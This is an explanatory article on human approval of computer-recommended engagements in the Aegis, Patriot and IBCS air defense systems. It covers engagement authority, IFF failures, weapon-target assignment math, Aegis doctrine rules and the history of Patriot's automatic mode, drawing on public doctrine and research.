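# Human approval of computer-recommended shots in air and missile defense: Aegis, Patriot and IBCS

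## What the operator of an air defense system approves

Air and missile defense systems find aircraft, missiles and drones in flight and destroy them before they reach their targets. Each system connects radars and computers to launchers, which fire missiles called interceptors. *Meaning-less Human Control* (Bode and Watts, 2021), a study of how much control people keep over such weapons, cites an estimate that 89 states operate them. Computers took over some of the work because crews became too slow for it. *Comparison of Combat System Architectures for Future Surface Combatants* (Young, 1992) attributes this change in the United States Navy to radar-directed missiles, because coordinating radar and missile took continuous calculation that no crew could do by hand.

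In American systems, a person still approves the shot, can stop it, or has approved it in advance by rule. By the time that person acts, the computer has usually supplied most of the reasons for firing, so it matters what the approval covers.

### Three American systems

Engagement authority is the right to order fire on a track, the system's running record of one detected object. Under the U.S. Army's *FM 3-01* (2020), the field manual for its air defense units, this right starts with the joint force commander, who leads all the services in a theater of war. It is delegated to an area air defense commander, then to regional commanders, and sometimes to a battalion or a single battery. Commanders at every level also have a right of self-defense when attacked.

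Aegis, the Navy's shipboard system, defends its own ship and nearby vessels, and it can cover ports and airfields ashore until land-based defenses arrive. The Navy first deployed it in 1983 on a new class of cruisers and later put it on destroyers. Young lists its main parts as a phased-array radar (one that steers its beam electronically instead of turning), a command and display system, a weapon control system, launchers and missiles. The crew sits in the Combat Information Center, a room of consoles inside the ship. Either the captain or the tactical action officer, the watch officer who runs the fight on the captain's behalf, may order a shot.

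Patriot is the Army's mobile system for defending places on land, such as air bases and ports, against aircraft, cruise missiles and tactical ballistic missiles. Ballistic missiles arc down onto their targets and leave little time to respond. A battery has one radar, several launchers and an engagement control station, the cabin where the crew works. A battalion headquarters coordinates several batteries. The crew seldom decides alone whether to fire. Army officers command Patriot units, but the area air defense commander controls their fire, and orders to shoot at aircraft typically come down by voice and data link. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who first worked on Patriot in the late 1970s, wrote in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that the Air Force still held engagement authority over every Patriot shot.

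The Integrated Air and Missile Defense Battle Command System, or IBCS, is a command network that the Army built to replace the separate control systems of its weapons. It has no weapons of its own and defends whatever the connected launchers can reach. Williams (2026), in *IBCS And The Future Of Offensive And Defensive Integrated Fires*, describes its principle as "any sensor, best weapon". Any connected radar can contribute to the air picture, and the system works out which weapon on the network suits each threat. Williams is technical director of the Army office that manages the program, so he describes what the network should do from its developer's perspective. Data passes through the Engagement Operations Center, and crews at every level of command use the same type of screen, so an operator need not sit beside the radar or the launcher. Battalions and smaller units generally control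 the engagements, but the Army may also give engagement authority to a brigade or to the theater's senior air defense command.

### One object, from detection to assessment

The Army divides a Patriot battery's response to a possible air threat into six stages: surveil, detect, track and identify, threat evaluation and weapons assignment, engage, and assess. The operator approves a shot at the start of the "engage" stage, after the system has done nearly all of its analysis.

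**Detect.** The radar sweeps its sector and the computer registers an echo. The crew has little to do, because commanders have already decided where to point the radar, which on Patriot covers only part of the horizon. They have also decided how much it may transmit, since anti-radiation missiles home on a radar's emissions.

The computer links successive radar echoes into a track with a position, speed, height and heading. It also matches it against tracks that other units report over data links. An operator can watch for clutter and for one aircraft that appears on the screen as two.

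To **classify** a track, the computer compares it with the flight behavior of known kinds of object and assigns a type, such as aircraft, cruise missile or ballistic missile. Operators can add information the radar cannot measure, such as an intelligence report or knowledge of where friendly aircraft are flying. The Army's definition of classification also covers an object's nationality, but separating what an object is from whose it is makes it easier to see where an error occurred.

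**Identify.** The system or a person then labels the track friendly, hostile or unknown. Commanders publish criteria for declaring a track hostile. An aircraft may count as hostile if it attacks something, takes up an attack posture or fails to give the proper friendly code; a drone may count as hostile if it surveys friendly forces. Ballistic missiles generally count as hostile by type, so a track wrongly classified as one in the previous step can also be identified as hostile, as happened with a false missile track in one of the Patriot shootdowns of 2003. The highest level of command able to manage the fight normally has the authority to identify tracks. Patriot can also identify them automatically. According to a 1987 U.S. Army manual, it has automatic and manual settings for identification, separate from those for engagement, so a crew may control the firing decision while the computer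 identifies targets.

The computer estimates what each object is heading for and where and when it would land, then ranks the threats. People influence the ranking mostly in advance, through a list of defended places that the joint force commander has prioritized.

The computer pairs the track with a launcher and an interceptor, based on distance and other factors. Commanders influence the pairing through the method of fire. In a salvo, two missiles leave different launchers almost together. In shoot-look-shoot, the defense fires once, checks the result and fires again if the target survived and time allows.

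According to *Patriot Battalion and Battery Operations*, the U.S. Army manual for Patriot crews, the system shows the operator the results of its evaluation, with the hostile and threatening tracks identified and ranked. Depending on the setting, it then either fires automatically or waits for the operator to command "engage". The operator can override it in both cases.

**Fire.** The computer sends the launcher its commands, including the missile's first turn, and the radar follows the missile in flight. A person can still intervene, but the effect depends on which order they give. "Cease engagement" stops further firing at the track but lets missiles already in the air continue. "Hold fire" is the emergency order, which also requires the crew to stop missiles in flight if the equipment allows it.

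**Assess.** The system or the operator checks whether the target is gone. If it is still coming, the sequence returns to the pairing step with less time left.

### Identification friend or foe

Much of the judgment at the identification step depends on identification friend or foe (IFF), in which the defender's equipment sends a coded radio signal and a transponder aboard a friendly aircraft answers automatically. A valid answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly. A missing answer is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly fighter with a broken transponder fails to answer, just as an enemy aircraft or missile does. The Army nonetheless counts a missing answer among the grounds for declaring an aircraft hostile, which is reasonable only as long as both the defender's equipment and the aircraft's transponder work.

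Identification friend or foe (IFF) can fail in the aircraft or in the defender's equipment. A friendly aircraft may not answer because its transponder is broken, switched off or set to the wrong code. It may also answer correctly, but a fault in the defender's receiver, or between the receiver and the operator's display, keeps the answer from appearing. In both cases the operator sees a track without a friendly mark, and an enemy aircraft would look the same.

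The remedy depends on which side the fault is on. If one aircraft's transponder is dead, a radio call to the pilot may clear it up. A fault on the defender's side can remove the friendly mark from every friendly aircraft at once, and a crew might notice that if somebody knows the equipment is unreliable. When the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American fighter in December 2024, the trouble was at least partly on the ship's side. Task & Purpose quotes a finding of "material deficiencies" in the ship's IFF equipment. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that investigators wrote of "expectation and false belief" that IFF and Link 16, the data link between ships and aircraft, were working.

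Air defenders use procedural identification as well as IFF, sorting aircraft by agreed routes, heights and times. Keeping to a published corridor gives a plane some protection. That protection weakens when the plane is damaged, short of fuel or on a changed mission, which is often when its transponder or radio is least dependable too.

### Three questions and one button

An operator who commands "engage" approves three judgments: the object is hostile, the defense should fire on it now, and this launcher should do so with this interceptor.

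Army doctrine treats them as separate matters. The right to identify a track and the right to order fire on it are distinct authorities, and different people may hold them. Weapons control status, the general rule in force for an area and a period, governs how the first question bears on the second:

- Under *weapons hold*, a unit may fire only in self-defense or on orders from above, even at a track that everyone agrees is hostile.
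- Under *weapons tight*, the normal status, it may fire only at tracks identified as hostile.
- Under *weapons free*, it may fire at anything not positively identified as friendly.

Under *weapons free*, a crew may fire at an object without establishing that it is hostile, as long as nobody has identified it as a friend. A failed transponder is enough to leave a friendly aircraft unidentified.

An operator can also be right on one question and wrong on another. The object may be an enemy missile that another battery has already fired at, so a second shot wastes an interceptor. Or it may be a cheap drone that does need shooting down, but the recommended interceptor will be needed for a ballistic missile ten minutes later. Williams writes that one purpose of IBCS is to save advanced interceptors for harder targets.

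At the console, the operator usually answers the three questions with one press. The system shows a track already marked hostile, ranked and matched to a launcher, and the operator accepts all of this at once. The Army lists identification, fire control and weapons control as separate functions of a fire control crew, but it allows one person to perform several of them when the pace of combat permits. It specifically allows one position to cover identification and fire control in light to moderate fighting.

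The operator can check some of the three answers better than others. No one could redo the computer's arithmetic for the choice of launcher in the time available. To check the timing, the operator has the predicted arrival and little else. In judging whether the target is hostile, the operator may have information that the computer lacks, for instance that a flight of friendly aircraft is on its way home. A hurried approval does not show which of the three questions the operator considered, if any.

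### Approval before firing, veto and standing approval

The forms of human approval differ in what happens when the person does nothing.

When approval is required before firing, the system recommends a shot and waits for the operator. The standard example is Patriot's semi-automatic mode, in which, by Hawley's account, the system will not fire unless the operator authorizes the engagement. A distracted or hesitant operator can therefore cause a missed interception.

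In Patriot's automatic mode, the operator has a veto, and the system fires unless the operator uses it. The doctrinal order for stopping a shot, "engage hold", blocks automatic engagement of one specified track and leaves the rest of the system running. Commanders use it mainly to avoid firing twice at the same target. A distracted operator may fail to stop an unwanted shot, possibly at a friendly aircraft.

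With standing approval, a commander switches on a rule before the object appears, and the system engages whatever matches the rule without a further decision. Hawley describes an early and extreme case in Safeguard, an American system for intercepting nuclear missiles that was briefly in service in the 1970s. Once it had a green light to start, he writes, the computer fought the battle. Aegis allows narrower standing approvals, with rules that apply only to tracks of a certain speed, height and direction. Standing approval differs from *weapons free* in that nobody has to look at the object before the system fires. *Weapons free* permits fire but may still leave a person to choose each shot, as when a soldier with a shoulder-fired missile looks at the aircraft before pulling the trigger.

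Bode and Watts argue that when a system operates at machine speed, required approval becomes a time-limited veto in practice. They seem right about deliberation, since an operator with a few seconds can do little more than go along with the recommendation under either arrangement. But they seem to overstate the similarity in outcomes. If the operator freezes, loses the display or is unsure, a system that requires approval holds its fire, while one that only allows a veto shoots, even if the target is a friendly aircraft with a dead transponder.

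A higher headquarters can also either approve a battery's shots or only veto them. Under centralized control, a battery must ask the headquarters for permission to fire. Under decentralized control, the battery fires on its own judgment while the headquarters watches and intervenes only by exception. A battery that has lost all contact operates autonomously under the last rules and orders it received, and its commander carries full responsibility. The Army uses centralized control to protect friendly aircraft and decentralized control to make sure that enemy aircraft come under fire as soon as they are in range. The person at the console may therefore be making the decision or only carrying out that of an officer who may be many kilometers away, looking at a picture that the same computers helped produce.

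## How the computer matches interceptors to threats

Each calculation behind a recommended shot takes the previous result as given, so an early mistake carries through to the recommendation. The mathematics of the last step, choosing an interceptor, is public and decades old, but the numbers that fielded systems use in it are mostly secret.

### From track to ranked threat

The computer classifies a track by applying rules to its speed, height and angle of climb or dive. In simplified form, an object that rises above the atmosphere and falls back along an arc is a ballistic missile. An object that cruises level at 800 kilometers an hour is probably an aircraft, although some cruise missiles fly the same way. A fast, steep dive toward the radar suggests an anti-radiation missile. A fighter jet descending toward its base can produce similar measurements, and in 2003 Patriot misclassified a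 British jet as an anti-radiation missile.

The IFF reply counts toward the track's identification. Patriot has more identification labels than friendly, hostile and unknown. The U.S. Army's *Operations and Training Patriot* (1987) also lists "true friend", "assumed friend" and "special friend". An assumed friend is presumably a track with weaker evidence behind it than a true friend. The computer drops these distinctions at the next step, when it either puts a track on the list of targets or leaves it off.

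It is much easier to judge whether a ballistic missile is a threat than whether an aircraft is. *Distributed Weapons Coordination Conceptual Framework* (Shafer, Phillippi and colleagues, 2002) describes both cases from the viewpoint of the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, which has worked on naval air defense for decades. For a ballistic missile, the computer extends the missile's arc forward to an estimated impact point. If that point lies within a set distance of a defended place, allowing for error in the track, the computer treats the missile as a threat. The method goes wrong mainly when the track is inaccurate, or when a launch produces a cluster of objects and the computer projects the path of the wrong one.

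Aircraft and cruise missiles can turn, so it is hard to predict their destination from their present course. Shafer and colleagues expect the rules for evaluating them to combine position, course and speed with the track's history, changes in height or acceleration, the type of vehicle and its identification. Hills and the horizon interrupt the radar's view, which can break the track's history. Uncertain identification can delay the whole evaluation.

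The computer then ranks the threats, based partly on how soon each would arrive and how valuable its likely target is. These factors can conflict, since a missile 40 seconds from a supply depot is more urgent than one 90 seconds from a crowded air base, but less important. Shafer and colleagues add that a ballistic missile may move up the list if its type or launch site suggests a nuclear, chemical or biological warhead.

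### Which interceptors can reach it

Before choosing an interceptor, the computer checks which ones could work at all. Engineers call this check engageability. It starts with geometry and time.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a threat is 60 kilometers away and approaching at one kilometer a second. The interceptor averages the same speed, and the defenders want to destroy the threat at least 15 kilometers out. An interceptor launched now meets the threat after 30 seconds, at a distance of 30 kilometers. One launched 30 seconds from now meets it at exactly 15 kilometers. Any later launch would meet the threat too close in, even if the operator approved it.

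The interceptor also needs guidance. In the Patriot of 1987, the ground radar steered the missile until shortly before impact. The radar then aimed a special signal at the target. The missile picked up the reflection and sent its measurements to the ground computer, which sent back steering corrections. The radar therefore had to track the target and stay in contact with the missile until impact. Some newer interceptors carry their own seekers for the end of the flight, but many still depend on outside tracking for most of it.

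Guiding interceptors takes up radar capacity. Shafer and colleagues note that each weapon system has a limited number of interceptors and can support only so many engagements at once. A shot that is geometrically possible may also endanger people on the ground or interfere with other operations. These checks produce a list of possible interceptor-threat pairs, each with an estimated probability of success.

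### The assignment formula

If one threat arrives alone, choosing from this list is simple. The choice gets harder when several arrive together, because an interceptor spent on one of them is not available for the others. Operations researchers, who apply mathematics to military and industrial planning, call this the weapon-target assignment problem. Ahuja, Kumar and colleagues (2003), in *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for the Weapon Target Assignment Problem*, give the standard form, which is to minimize

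$$\sum_{j=1}^{n} V_j \prod_{i=1}^{m} (1-p_{ij})^{x_{ij}}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- *j* numbers the threats from 1 to *n*, and *i* numbers the types of weapon from 1 to *m*.
- *V_j* is the value of threat *j*. In air defense, this is the harm to expect if the threat gets through.
- *p_ij* is the probability that one weapon of type *i* destroys threat *j*, so 1 − *p_ij* is the probability that the threat survives that shot.
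- *x_ij* is the number of weapons of type *i* that the plan sends at threat *j*. This is the only quantity the computer chooses, and it must be a whole number, zero or more.

A plan also cannot use more weapons of any type than the defense has. If *W_i* is the stock of type *i*, then the sum of *x_ij* over all threats cannot exceed *W_i*.

The product is the chance that a threat survives everything fired at it. Two shots that each succeed with probability 0.8 leave a survival chance of 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent. Multiplying by *V_j* gives the expected loss from that threat, and the sum is the expected loss from all threats. Military rules can be added as extra conditions. For example, a policy of firing two missiles at every ballistic missile sets a minimum of two weapons for each of those threats.

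The multiplication is valid only if shots succeed or fail independently, which is not always true. In a Patriot flight test described in the fiscal year 2020 report of DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, both interceptors missed because an error in a new process for updating the missile software had kept their seekers from starting to look for the target. The second missile therefore did not have the independent chance of success that the formula requires.

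A small case shows how the formula works. Threat A is worth 10 and threat B is worth 6. The defense has two weapons. Weapon 1 destroys A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.8. Weapon 2 destroys A with probability 0.8 but B with only 0.2. If the defense fires both weapons, there are four possible plans:

| Plan | Expected loss from A | Expected loss from B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapon 1 at A, weapon 2 at B | 10 × 0.1 = 1.0 | 6 × 0.8 = 4.8 | 5.8 |
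| Weapon 1 at B, weapon 2 at A | 10 × 0.2 = 2.0 | 6 × 0.2 = 1.2 | 3.2 |
| Both at A | 10 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.2 | 6.0 | 6.2 |
| Both at B | 10.0 | 6 × 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.96 | 10.96 |

The single most useful shot is weapon 1 at A, which removes 9 points of expected loss. If a planner takes it first, only weapon 2 is left. It would remove 1.2 points at B or 0.8 at A, so it goes to B, leaving an expected loss of 5.8. The best plan starts with a less useful shot, weapon 1 at B, because weapon 2 is not much use against B but is nearly as good as weapon 1 against A. Weapon 2 then goes to A, leaving an expected loss of 3.2.

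### Searching for the best plan

The case above has four possible plans. With 20 different weapons and 20 threats, there are 20²⁰ plans, or about 10²⁶, which is too many for a computer to try.

Researchers usually trace the problem to a 1958 article by Alan Manne in the journal *Operations Research*. Manne described a reformulation, which he credited to George Dantzig, a founder of linear programming, that uses logarithms to turn the product of a threat's chances of surviving each shot into a sum. Each weapon then adds a fixed amount of effect against a given threat, and each unit of effect halves the threat's chance of survival. A shot with a kill probability of 0.5 adds one unit, and a shot with 0.75 adds two. This form is easier to approximate with standard methods.

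In 1986 Stuart Lloyd and Hans Witsenhausen showed that the problem of matching interceptors to threats is NP-complete. No known method solves every case of such a problem without the computing time growing explosively with the problem's size, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. This result concerns the worst cases, though. *How Best to Handle a Dicey Situation* (2014) calls the problem "at least weakly" NP-complete, a label for problems that may be hard only when the input numbers are very large or very finely specified. It also shows that for a fixed number of threats, a computer can get as close to the optimum as desired in manageable time.

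The **greedy method**, or maximum marginal return, repeatedly makes whichever single assignment reduces the expected loss most. It is very fast, and Ahuja and colleagues note that it gives the best possible plan when all weapons are identical. The weapons in the example differ, and the greedy plan has an expected loss of 5.8 instead of 3.2.

**Exact methods** guarantee the best plan. Branch and bound, a common exact method, fixes one assignment at a time and makes an optimistic estimate of how good any plan with the assignments fixed so far could be. If that estimate is worse than a complete plan the computer has already found, it drops every plan with those assignments. Once it has the plan that scores 3.2 (lower is better), it can drop every plan that sends weapon 1 to A, because none of them scores below 5.8. Ahuja and colleagues solved a case with 80 weapons and 80 threats this way, but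 it took about 16 hours on a 2003 desktop computer.

**Improvement methods** start from a reasonable plan and swap weapons between threats as long as swapping helps. In the example, one swap turns the greedy plan into the best one. On the case that took 16 hours to solve exactly, the same team's search of this kind took under a fifth of a second and came within 0.0003 percent of the optimum. More recently, Bertsimas and Paskov (2025), in *Solving Large-Scale Weapon Target Assignment Problems in Seconds Using Branch-Price-And-Cut*, report exact solutions in seconds for problems that used to take hours, and they scale their method to 10,000 weapons and 10,000 threats on a laptop.

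All of this concerns the static problem, in which the defense knows every threat and fires everything in one round. In the dynamic problem, as in shoot-look-shoot, it fires some weapons, sees what survived and then assigns the rest. The computer has to decide how many interceptors to hold back, possibly for threats that have not appeared yet. *Distributed Marginal Return* (2026) describes versions in which kill probabilities decay with time or the values of defended places change between rounds. Researchers also disagree about what to optimize. Some maximize the destruction of targets, while others protect particular places or limit the cost of weapons. A plan that is optimal for one aim can be poor for another, so somebody has to choose the aim before the computer can find the best plan.

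Calculation speed no longer seems to be the main obstacle to solving the static problem for one battery or ship. The quality of a plan depends more on the values, the probabilities and the list of threats.

### When one of the threats is a friendly jet

Suppose B in the example is a friendly jet with a dead transponder. The formula has no term for the chance that a target is not hostile, so B keeps its value of 6 and the computer still ranks the 3.2 plan above the 5.8 plan.

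The "better" plan fires the more effective weapon at B, the friendly jet, which gives the jet an 80 percent chance of being destroyed, compared with 20 percent under the greedy plan. It also defends less well against A, with an expected loss of 2.0 instead of 1.0. If the computer had known that B was friendly, it would have fired both weapons at A, leaving an expected loss of 0.2.

With other numbers, the greedy plan could be the more dangerous one for the jet. In general, a good optimizer makes fire more effective against whatever is on the list, including anything listed by mistake.

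Leaving identity out of the formula is reasonable because the pairing step only has to handle tracks that someone has already cleared as targets, but it discards information about how certain each identification is. A jet that is 60 percent likely to be hostile and one that is 99 percent likely both enter the sum as threats.

The calculation could also account for uncertainty about B's identity. Let *h* be the probability that B is hostile and *F* the loss from destroying a friendly jet. Shooting at B then reduces the expected loss only if *h* × *V_B* is greater than (1 − *h*) × *F*. If losing a friendly jet counts ten times as heavily as letting a hostile B through, *h* must exceed 10/11, or about 91 percent, to justify a shot at B, even with an interceptor to spare.

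The arithmetic is easy, but the inputs are hard to get. Someone would have to express the death of a friendly pilot in the same units as damage to a port. The estimate of *h* would come partly from the IFF equipment and classification rules that may have caused the mistake, so a faulty receiver could produce an estimate that is wrong but looks certain. An operator with information from another source can therefore sometimes catch an error that a better formula would repeat.

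### Using one unit's radar to guide another's interceptor

The engageability check traditionally assumed that a launcher works with its own radar. Integrated fire control drops that assumption. Bonnie Young (2005), in *Future Integrated Fire Control*, a concept paper from the defense contractor Northrop Grumman, describes several forms:

- In *launch on remote*, a unit fires on the basis of another unit's radar data and then tracks the target with its own radar.
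- In *engage on remote*, the other unit's data can support the whole engagement.
- In *forward pass*, another unit takes over the interceptor in flight.
- In *remote fire*, someone at another unit makes the decision to launch.

The main benefit of sharing tracking data is that a ship can engage threats beyond its own horizon. A low-flying cruise missile stays below that horizon until it is close, even though the ship's interceptors could fly much farther. An aircraft overhead can see the missile earlier and send the ship tracking data. Shafer and colleagues report that live-fire tests in Hawaii demonstrated this use of an aircraft with a ship's interceptors. The Navy's Cooperative Engagement Capability, a network for sharing radar data, lets one Aegis ship engage a target using data from another.

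Sharing radars also multiplies the possible pairings. Five units, each with one radar and one launcher, have at most five ways to engage a given threat if each launcher can use only its own radar. If any radar can guide any interceptor, they have 25. If one radar can supply the launch data and another can guide the missile in flight, they have up to 125. Terrain, range and incompatible equipment rule out many of these, but many more remain than anyone could compare by hand. IBCS applies this kind of sharing to the Army's launchers and radars.

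Progress in linking existing systems has been uneven. A flight test in October 2020 was meant to demonstrate launch on remote with Patriot. According to DOT&E, the Missile Defense Agency and the Army planned to send Patriot tracking data from the radar of THAAD, the Army's system for intercepting ballistic missiles at higher altitude. The target went off course soon after launch, and safety officers destroyed it before the THAAD radar found it.

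Bonnie Young proposes that every unit run the same algorithms on the same shared data, so that all units reach the same recommendation without waiting for a central headquarters. This avoids duplicate shots and delays. She wants local operators to approve launches in many cases and to be able to override the use of their own weapons at all times. Because the units share data and algorithms, their agreement is no evidence that the recommendation is right. If the shared data marks a friendly jet as hostile, every unit's computer will make the same mistake, and an operator who calls a neighboring unit for a second opinion may hear the same wrong answer.

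### What is public about fielded systems

Patriot and Aegis probably don't use the textbook formula. Shafer and colleagues write that practical constraints generally make shot selection intractable for pure textbook methods, although modified versions may help. Their example of a recommendation uses a much simpler rule, which is to prefer the shot with the earliest predicted intercept.

They also describe how units divided up threats as of 2002. Within a Patriot battalion, the batteries sent estimates of their performance to the battalion's command post, which compared them and recommended which battery should shoot. Aegis ships could use a "first launch" rule, under which the first ship to fire announced it and the others held back planned shots at the same track if it was not too late. The rule prevents waste but does not optimize the match between interceptors and threats. If the ship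 with weapon 1 in the example fires first and takes the more valuable threat, the group ends up with the plan that has a cost of 5.8.

Navy documents confirm that people can have different degrees of control over pairing. *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, a specification for the contents of combat system manuals, requires sections on manual, semiautomatic and automatic pairing, on the computer recommendations that operators see, and on pairing when equipment is damaged. It gives no thresholds or formulas.

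Outsiders do not know the exact speeds and angles that separate one class of object from another in current systems, how those systems trade urgency against the value of the target, or what kill probabilities they assume. The Army's 1987 Patriot manual was approved for public release, but the Army put the system's effectiveness data in a classified companion volume. Ahuja and colleagues also lacked classified data, so they tested their methods on random numbers, with every kill probability between 0.60 and 0.90. The shot at B in the example, with a probability of 0.2, is below that range.

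## Approval and automatic modes in Aegis and Patriot

Once the computer has matched an interceptor to a track, the system's mode determines whether it fires automatically or waits for a person to approve the shot. Aegis and Patriot can each do both, but Aegis gives its crew finer control over automatic fire. An Aegis crew can limit it to tracks that meet conditions the crew chooses, while Patriot's automatic mode works more like a single on-off switch.

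### Doctrine statements on Aegis

Military writers usually use "doctrine" to mean official guidance on how to fight, but on an Aegis ship a "doctrine statement" is an if-then rule in the combat system. It lists conditions, such as a range of speeds or an area of sky, and an action that the computer carries out on every track that meets them.

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, describe three kinds of rule that sort tracks without firing at them:

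- *IFF doctrine* automatically sends the coded identification question to tracks within a set area.
- *Identification doctrine* labels a track friendly, unknown or hostile from its location, speed, course and IFF reply.
- *Drop-track doctrine* removes a track from the display if it fits the description of a false one, such as an echo from bad weather.

The crew can switch these rules on separately or together. An identification rule broad enough to label every fast, silent track in a certain sector hostile will also mislabel a returning jet with a dead transponder. A drop-track rule with loose criteria could hide a real drone.

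Two more rules concern firing. Under *Auto SM* (SM stands for Standard Missile, the ship's interceptor), the system picks out threatening tracks and alerts the crew, who must order the shot themselves. Under *Auto-Special*, the system fires at any threat that meets the set conditions unless a person halts the engagement, so turning the rule on approves those shots in advance. When neither rule is on, sailors evaluate the track and order the shot by hand.

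Kahn and colleagues based this description on a 1991 Navy training manual and a 2003 Naval Postgraduate School thesis, so names and details may have changed since. The description fits the Navy's specification for combat system manuals, *MIL-DTL-24784/3B (SH)*, which distinguishes manual, semiautomatic and automatic operation. The specification calls for a volume that explains the capabilities and limits of each mode, to help crews develop their ship's doctrine. It covers fire at submarines, surface ships and targets ashore as well as air defense.

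Sailors may also do more than the active rules require. Kahn and colleagues write that several qualified officers and enlisted sailors help identify a track, and that they can do so by hand even when the system is in an automatic mode.

### Who switches the rules on, and what keeps the weapons from firing

Kahn and colleagues do not say which officers may activate each rule, but *Battle Orders*, a Navy training slide for future captains, gives a general answer. According to the slide, a captain's written orders to the watch should cover the captain's philosophy for fighting the ship and the choice of equipment modes. The notes also include the question of how much latitude to give the tactical action officer in releasing weapons. The captain thus decides in advance which modes the watch may use, and the tactical action officer works within those limits. The slide covers Navy ships in general,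 so it does not establish who controls Auto-Special. A captain might reasonably let the tactical action officer use Auto SM freely but require the captain's own order for Auto-Special.

Weapon posture applies to all weapons at once. *Battle Group Operations*, a slide from the same Navy collection, describes numbered postures, and in postures 1, 2 and 3 no weapon can fire until operators move the system into a more tactical mode. In those postures, an active firing rule should have no effect, even if a track meets all the rule's conditions. In a note, the instructor tells officers that they "should notice now" that they cannot shoot, which suggests that some had missed it. A low posture guards against accidental launches, but the crew needs time to leave it.

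### One rule and two tracks

Suppose that a captain expects an attack by low-flying cruise missiles and switches on an Auto-Special rule with five conditions. The numbers here are invented. The system fires at a track if:

- its label is unknown or hostile,
- it is within 30 kilometers of the ship,
- it is flying below 100 meters,
- its speed is between 200 and 350 meters a second, and
- its course will take it within 2 kilometers of the ship.

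A cruise missile comes over the horizon 28 kilometers away, flying at 280 meters a second and a height of 10 meters, and would reach the ship in 100 seconds. Under the IFF rule, the system sends the coded question and gets no answer, so the identification rule labels the track unknown. The missile's course leads almost straight to the ship. All five conditions hold, so the system pairs the track with an interceptor and fires, with no action required from the crew at any step.

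Under Auto SM, the same track would produce an alert, and the crew would use part of the 100 seconds to decide. Under manual control, a sailor would first have to notice the track and label it.

Now suppose a damaged friendly jet is returning to a nearby aircraft carrier. Its transponder has failed, and it is flying 80 meters up at 230 meters a second on a course that passes one kilometer from the ship. It also meets all five conditions, so the system fires at it unless someone intervenes.

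The captain could have lowered the height limit to 50 meters, which would have spared the jet. But the rule would then not have covered a missile flying at 60 meters, and the crew would have had to engage it manually. The captain could also have excluded the corridor that returning aircraft use, but an enemy who learned where it was could have attacked through it. Limiting the rule to hostile tracks would have helped only if the identification rule did not label the silent jet hostile. Each of these changes protects some friendly aircraft but weakens the automatic defense against some missiles, and no setting of the five conditions avoids this tradeoff.

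### Patriot's settings

In Patriot's semi-automatic mode an operator authorizes each shot, while in automatic mode the operator can only veto shots. Hawley sees the semi-automatic mode as a modest step beyond Hawk, Patriot's predecessor, but the automatic mode as a break with everything earlier in its class.

If crews can freely combine these modes with the separate manual and automatic settings for identification, there are four ways to run the system:

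| Identification | Engagement | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Semi-automatic | Whether the track is hostile, then whether to fire |
| Automatic | Semi-automatic | Whether to fire at a track that the computer has labeled |
| Manual | Automatic | Whether the track is hostile, and afterwards whether to stop the shot |
| Automatic | Automatic | Whether to stop the shot |

When identification is manual and engagement is automatic, an operator who labels a track hostile may trigger a shot. Pressing the button feels like answering only the question of whose object it is, but the system treats it as an answer to all three questions.

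The Army can also use different modes for ballistic missiles and aircraft. Hawley writes that batteries in 2003 were in "tactical ballistic missile automatic mode", in which the system fires by itself at tracks it classifies as ballistic missiles. A person can still authorize every shot at an aircraft. This split makes sense because a ballistic missile leaves very little time to respond and has no crew.

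The split relies on the computer's classification, however. If the computer misclassifies interference or an aircraft as a ballistic missile, the track comes under the automatic setting. The system then no longer waits for approval, as it would for an aircraft, from a person who might have caught the mistake.

### From Safeguard to the Scuds

Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, the 1970s system for intercepting nuclear missiles. He says a systems engineer at Patriot's main contractor told him that the company had adapted the logic for automatic engagements from Safeguard. This account relies on Hawley's memory of one conversation, but he was working on Patriot's development at the time and had good access to the people who built it.

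Safeguard would have fought at the edge of space during a nuclear war. Few friendly objects would have been there, and Hawley notes that commanders would have accepted very high risks. Patriot works lower down, in airspace it shares with friendly aircraft, where the computer is more likely to misclassify or misidentify a track.

Hawley took part in studies of Patriot from the late 1970s until the Army fielded it in January 1984. Some people in the Army wanted automatic mode to be the preferred way of operating. The studies supported the opposite view for ordinary air threats because the engagement rules were "brittle", meaning they handled unusual or ambiguous situations badly. In its first tactical guidance, the Army told units not to use automatic mode. According to Hawley, Patriot had the mode anyway because the logic was available and a mostly automatic defense might be useful in some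 Cold War situations, such as a saturation attack.

In 1988 the Army began upgrades that gave Patriot a limited ability to intercept ballistic missiles. In the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq fired Scuds, which are crude tactical ballistic missiles. Hawley writes that engagements with such missiles are too complex and fast for a person to take part in each step, and that Patriot crews switched to automatic mode for them.

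Hawley writes about what the Army learned from the Gulf War, not how well Patriot did against the Scuds, which analysts have long disputed. Crews reported near misses with friendly aircraft after classification and identification errors in automatic mode, but Patriot shot down none of them. The Army was pleased with the system and grew complacent. In 1992 Hawley wrote a paper on the risks of automated air defense and urged system and training developers to be careful with automatic mode, without success.

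Kahn and colleagues report that an Army manual of 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, 18 years after the Army had told units to avoid it. The manual's reason for ballistic missiles, which they quote, is that crews have very little time once the system has classified a track as one. This is a strong reason to fire automatically at ballistic missiles, but a much weaker one for aircraft, which usually leave crews more time and are more likely to be friendly.

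### Few places to intervene

Hawley's main objection to the automatic mode is that it is "mostly an all-or-none operating mode". He would like more of what he calls decision leverage points, places in the process where an operator can influence the computer's logic while it runs. For example, an operator might want the system to keep firing automatically at ballistic missiles from the north but require approval before firing at anything from the south, where friendly jets are landing. The operator might also want to confirm any shot at a supposed anti-radiation missile, because a descending jet can look like one.

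In automatic mode, the operator could do little of this. Crews could use the "engage hold" order to stop automatic fire at one track, or they could leave the mode. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, commanders improvised another control by keeping the launchers on standby while the engagement mode stayed automatic.

Kahn and colleagues attribute the difference between Patriot and Aegis to how the services chose to use them, since the two systems can do nearly the same things. The Navy's training and staffing favored the crew's judgment, while the Army's favored the machine's. According to the study, both automatic modes fire at threats that "meet set parameters".

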